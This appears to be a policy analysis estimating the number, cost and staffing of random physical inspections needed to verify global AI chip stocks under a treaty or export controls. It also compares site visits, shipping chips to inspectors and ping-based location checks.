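For a scenario several years ahead, Shavit assumed there would be ten million AI chips, more than five times the stock in 2022, each three times as fast as an H100. He wanted a 90% chance of catching a training run of about 10^25 operations anywhere on earth within 30 days of its end. His formula gives roughly 232,000 checks a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, or four or five each working day, this would take 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the IAEA had in 2021. He thought this pace was especially realistic if owners brought the chips to a central place.

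Baker deliberately assumed far more chips, 2.5 billion, and a much larger violation, in which the owner uses 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year. His formula for the yearly number of checks is

*F* × log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *M*/*N*),

where *M* is the number of chips a serious violation needs, *p* is the required chance of detection, and *F* is how many times a year inspectors draw a full sample. With one sample a year and *p* at 90%, the answer is 580,000 checks for a violation of 10,000 chips and 58,000 for one of 100,000.

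This is a variant of Shavit's formula without the term for weight snapshots. The two agree closely when *F* is 1 but differ if inspectors come more often. Setting *F* to 12 in Baker's version gives a 90% chance of detection every month but takes twelve times the work, whereas Shavit's formula spreads a single 90% chance over all the visits during a run.

Baker compared his figures with the IAEA's work in 2019 and 2020, when the agency carried out about 2,900 inspections a year. Its inspectors also verified 25,000 seals a year. Assuming 250 items at each of 560 facilities, he estimated that they examined 140,000 items a year in full inventories. His figures for chips range from less than half that number to about four times it. He argued that a world able to buy 2.5 billion AI chips would be much richer, so the burden relative to the world economy would be less than ten times the IAEA's and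 might be smaller than the IAEA's. He called these calculations extremely rough.

### The same estimates with today's chips

Epoch AI measures the world's stock in H100-equivalents, a unit of computing power in which a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. When it released its sales database in January 2026, its total was just over 15 million, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI now puts the total for the end of 2025 at 20.2 million.

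The computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If the total has grown at the same rate, it will reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

That is the amount sold, which is probably only slightly more than the amount in use. Epoch AI thinks a chip typically lasts three to six years. At this rate of growth, chips more than three years old make up only about 6% of the computing power ever sold.

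The number of physical chips is harder to determine. Josh You (2026) estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 Google TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, which together have as much computing power as two million H100s. If every chip in the world were that powerful, 50 million H100-equivalents would be 20 million chips. Whether the total is counted in chips or H100-equivalents matters little for the sample size, provided inspectors measure the violation in the same unit and divide their checks according to computing power.

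| Violation to catch | Stock assumed in 2023 | Checks a year, 2023 estimate | Checks a year, 50 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Shavit: a run of about 10^25 operations | 10 million chips, each equal to three H100s | 232,000 | 386,000 |
| Baker: 10,000 chips for a year | 2.5 billion chips | 580,000 | 11,500 |
| Baker: 100,000 chips for a year | 2.5 billion chips | 58,000 | 1,150 |

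Around the middle of 2026, the world's stock of AI accelerators probably passed the equivalent of 30 million H100s, the stock Shavit assumed. If each inspector made 1,000 checks, Shavit's scheme would now need 386 inspectors, about 40% more than the IAEA had in 2021. Baker's scheme would need between one and twelve.

Almost all of the large gap between the two estimates comes from the size of the violation each is meant to detect. Ten thousand H100s running for a year at full 16-bit speed perform about 3 × 10^26 operations, about 32 times as many as the run in Shavit's estimate. The rest of the gap comes from Shavit's allowance for chips that have not yet saved a snapshot. For runs of 10^26 operations, his method gives about 38,000 checks a year, which would require 38 inspectors.

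Thirty-eight inspectors will not be enough for long. If the stock keeps growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, the number of checks needed for a run of fixed size will grow at the same rate. If inspectors also lower the threshold to keep pace with training methods that become three times as efficient each year, the workload will grow by a factor of 7.5 a year, requiring about 290 inspectors after one year and more than 2,000 after two. An agreement that also restrains chip production and research would slow this growth. Without such restraints, inspectors would have to give up on detecting runs of this capability fairly soon.

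Inspectors would also visit American owners much more often than Chinese owners, even though the same rule would apply to both countries. About 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If inspectors sampled each country separately to detect a violation equal to 10,000 H100s, they would make about 8,300 checks a year in the United States and 1,150 in China.

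### What a check costs in computing time

Checking one chip usually means stopping others. If each check idles *k* chips for *d* days, *n* checks cost *nkd* chip-days out of the 365*N* available in a year. With the growth rule for *n*, the share of computing time lost is

*kd* × ln(1/*β*) / (365*D*).

The size of the register has cancelled out. A larger stock needs more checks, but it also has more computing time to lose.

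Baker assumed that each check takes 100 chips out of use for a day. With *D* at 10,000, 0.006% of all computing time is lost. To be cautious, he treated AI chips as if they produced all of the world's output, which makes the loss 0.006% of world output too. For comparison, he estimated that nuclear inspections reduce world output by 0.002%, because nuclear energy accounts for 0.4% of it and an average facility might lose two days of production a year. If AI chips produced a tenth of world output, the loss from checking them would be 0.0006%, less than the loss from nuclear inspections.

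These losses can be converted into money using an hourly price for chip time. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026). A $30,000 chip that lasts four years costs about 86 cents an hour, excluding the building, network and electricity. The table uses an invented price of $3 an hour and assumes one sample a year with *D* at 10,000. The last column shows the loss if every check had the same effect.

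| What one check stops | Chip-hours lost | Cost of one check | Share of all computing time lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A server with 8 chips, for 4 hours | 32 | $96 | 0.00008% |
| A rack with 72 chips, for 4 hours | 288 | $864 | 0.0008% |
| A training job on 100,000 chips, for 15 minutes | 25,000 | $75,000 | 0.07% |
| The same job, for 4 hours | 400,000 | $1.2 million | 1.1% |

Stopping a rack wastes little computing time, but stopping a large training job can waste a lot. The loss depends largely on whether the owner can move the work to spare machines and restart within minutes. Large jobs already have to recover from frequent interruptions. The Meta job with 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day would have had about nine a day on its 32,000 GPUs, if each server held eight of them, so one more pause for an inspection would hardly be noticeable.

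Inspectors can also check all the selected chips in a job during the same pause. If they select 2,302 chips from a register of ten million, a job running on 100,000 chips would contain about 23 of those selected. A separate 15-minute pause for each one would cost $1.7 million, against $75,000 for a single pause. But inspectors would be unable to reveal the sample in small batches, so they would have to watch all 23 chips from the moment they name them.

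### A few large sites or many small ones

The total cost of a year's inspections has three parts:

(visits × cost per visit) + (checks × cost per check) + (checks × computing lost per check).

This example assumes a register of ten million chips, a goal of 10,000 and 2,302 checks a year. Each visit takes four inspectors a week and costs $30,000, including their pay and travel. An inspector can make 40 visits a year. Each check costs another $500 for equipment and laboratory work, and stops a rack for four hours, which costs $864. All these prices are invented, but the proportions would hold even if the prices had fairly large errors.

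The chips could be at 20 sites with 500,000 each or at 2,000 sites with 5,000 each. Some sites do have 500,000 chips or more. Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, for example, was due to have a million of the company's Trainium2 chips running by January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation*.

| Sites and timing | Visits a year | Inspectors | Cost of visits | Checks and lost computing | Total |
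|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 sites, one round a year | 20 | 2 | $0.6 million | $3.1 million | $3.7 million |
| 20 sites, every month | 240 | 24 | $7.2 million | $3.1 million | $10.3 million |
| 2,000 sites, one round a year | about 1,370 | 137 | $41 million | $3 million | $44 million |
| 2,000 sites, every month | about 2,200 | 220 | $66 million | $3 million | $69 million |

With one round a year at 20 large sites, the checks and the lost computing make up most of the cost. Travel makes up most of the cost in the other three cases, and more than 90% of it at 2,000 sites. Each visit to a small site covers fewer than two selected chips on average.

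The same number of checks can therefore require two inspectors or 220. Shavit's figure of 1,000 chips per inspector is realistic where an inspector finds dozens of selected chips in one building. With monthly visits to 2,000 small sites, each inspector would check only about ten chips a year. An agreement that requires owners to keep their chips in fewer buildings could save more money than one that allows a smaller sample.

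Frequent visits are also much more expensive than frequent checks. Spreading the sample over twelve months adds almost no checks, but it nearly triples the total cost at 20 sites. At 2,000 sites it raises the cost by only a little over half, because a single yearly round already sends inspectors to most of them.

### Visiting the chips or shipping them

Inspectors can avoid most of the travel if the owner sends the selected chips to them. Shavit suggests a neutral inspection site for owners who don't want foreign inspectors in their data centres. AI chips generally sit in servers that staff can remove easily, and the owner could take out the storage drives before sending them. He thinks visits may be cheaper where one facility holds several of the selected chips.

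Visiting a site becomes cheaper than shipping when the site has five or more selected chips. This assumes that a sealed shipment costs $3,000 and keeps a tray of four chips out of use for two weeks. At $3 an hour per chip, the idle chips cost another $4,000, so shipping costs about $7,000 for each selected chip. A visit costs $30,000 plus $864 for each selected chip.

For the 2,000 small sites, shipping every selected chip would cut the total from $44 million to about $17 million, including the laboratory work. Spreading the shipments over the year would not raise that figure, whereas monthly visits would cost $69 million. For the 20 large sites, shipping would cost more than four times as much as one round of visits.

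The savings come with a loss of security, because an owner who packs the tray has time to restore the firmware or fetch a missing chip from elsewhere. If inspectors must travel to the site to seal the box, most of the savings disappear. A compromise would be to station a few people in each region who could reach any site within hours and escort the hardware to a nearby laboratory.

### CSET's comparison with ping-based checks

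Ping-based location checks, in which trusted servers time a chip's response, need no travel. In 2026, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared them with physical inspection as a way of finding smuggled chips.

Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen first considered five kinds of location check: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough.

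The researchers then simulated more than ten million scenarios, modelling what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would be likely to find. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks in any scenario. CSET concluded that the best system would probably combine ping-based checks with a small number of physical inspections, which Feldgoise considers especially useful for following up on suspicions.

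The budget above makes this result plausible. If 10,000 of ten million chips are missing, 2,302 random checks find 2.3 of them on average. The checks cost $3.7 million to $69 million in total, or $1.6 million to $30 million per missing chip found. According to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a ping-based system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. It could report thousands of missing chips, unless smugglers had found a way to make them respond to pings. Even at 50 times that cost, it would find each missing chip for far less money than random checks.

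But chips found per dollar is a measure for the police, who want as many leads as possible. Treaty inspectors need only one missing chip to show that a country has cheated, and a random sample is an efficient way to find one.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, about 3% of the 20.2 million sold worldwide. With a full list of all the chips sold and access to every one, auditors could have made about 70 random checks and had a 90% chance of finding at least one missing. That would only have confirmed that smuggling exists, which the US government already knew. Finding the many separate groups of smugglers would take far more checks, or checks aimed at the buyers most likely to be involved.

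CSET's comparison also concerns only location. A ping will not reveal that a chip in the right place has altered hardware or forbidden firmware.

### Who would inspect exported chips

Like CSET, Avellar and Grunewald would reserve on-site inspections for high-risk exports because inspections take so much labour and money. They base this partly on the limits of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. In July 2026 they described its budget as relatively small and its technology as outdated. The Trump administration has asked for $450 million for the bureau in 2027, which they think would not fully close the gap.

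The bureau would have to fund inspections of AI chips from the same money as its work on every other controlled product. One percent of the requested budget would pay for about 150 visits at $30,000 each. That would be plenty for annual visits to 20 large data centres abroad, but very few for hundreds of warehouses and small cloud companies.

The bureau's job is also getting bigger. A rule it announced in November 2026 adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026). The rule also covers some data centres that rent computing power to customers from restricted countries, and inspectors can't identify those customers by counting chips.

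Avellar and Grunewald therefore want companies, or independent auditors accredited by the bureau, to do much of the checking. No such accreditation exists yet. Nvidia now requires cloud operators outside the United States to run its location-checking software and will send inspectors to their sites, according to Udinmwen's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (2026). This adds inspectors at no cost to the government, but a company that inspects its own customers may lose sales by finding a violation. The alleged use of a "friendly" auditor in the dummy-server case is a reason to let someone other than the seller choose which sites and serial numbers to check.

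### When remote checks reduce the physical sample

If remote checks are so cheap, they might allow inspectors to visit fewer chips. Whether they do depends on what the owner can fake.

Remote checks help most when missing chips cannot respond to them. Suppose 10,000 of ten million chips are missing and another 40,000 are switched off or broken, so 50,000 fail to respond. Inspectors can sample those 50,000 separately, and one in five of them is missing. Physically checking 11 gives a 91% chance of finding at least one missing chip, whereas sampling from the whole register takes 2,302 checks to reach 90%.

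Remote checks can also reduce the sample by forcing a cheater to use more chips. If the owner cannot fake them, firmware confirmations every 30 days raise the goal number for a run of 10^26 operations from about 1,400 GB200s to 34,300. On a register of ten million chips, this lowers the sample needed to detect disabled firmware from about 16,500 chips to 670.

Both savings disappear if the owner can extract the chips' secret keys, because small devices at the declared sites could then use the keys to answer for the missing chips. The 50,000 silent chips would include none of the missing ones, so the 11 checks would find nothing and inspectors would need the full sample of 2,302 again.

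Inspectors also can't treat the remote check as an independent chance to catch each missing chip. An owner who can extract keys can do so for every chip they want to hide, so the check may catch almost all the missing chips or none of them.

Suppose inspectors think there is a 50% chance that the owner has such a method. They could then accept a 20% risk of a miss in the physical sample, because half of 20% is the 10% they allow overall. This reduces the sample from 2,302 to 1,609. But an owner who has the keys knows it, and faces an 80% chance of detection instead of 90%. The smaller sample may be acceptable against smugglers, most of whom will not have the keys, but against a rival state it weakens the inspection in exactly the situation the state would have prepared for.

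Remote location checks do not reduce the sample needed to detect tampering. If anything, they make physical examination more important. Extracting a key probably requires opening the chip, so examining a random sample for damage is one of the few ways to learn whether the remote results can be trusted.

Avellar and Grunewald note that delay-based checks also give little information about chips that are in shipping or warehouses and have not yet been switched on. This group is large while sales are growing so fast. If the total computing power ever sold grows 2.5 times a year, about a fifth of it left the factory in the last three months. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* adds that delivered chips may take additional time to come online. The dummy servers in the American smuggling case were supposedly in storage too. Inspectors should put stored chips in a separate stratum and check them as if the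 remote system did not exist.

David (in Somerville) (2026) argues in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a survey by a self-described non-expert, that the tools for checking what chips are doing are not ready. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. At $3 per chip-hour, keeping ten million chips off for a day costs $720 million, more than ten times the yearly cost of monthly visits to 2,000 sites. Better tools for checking chips remotely would save far more by letting the chips run than by reducing the number of inspectors.
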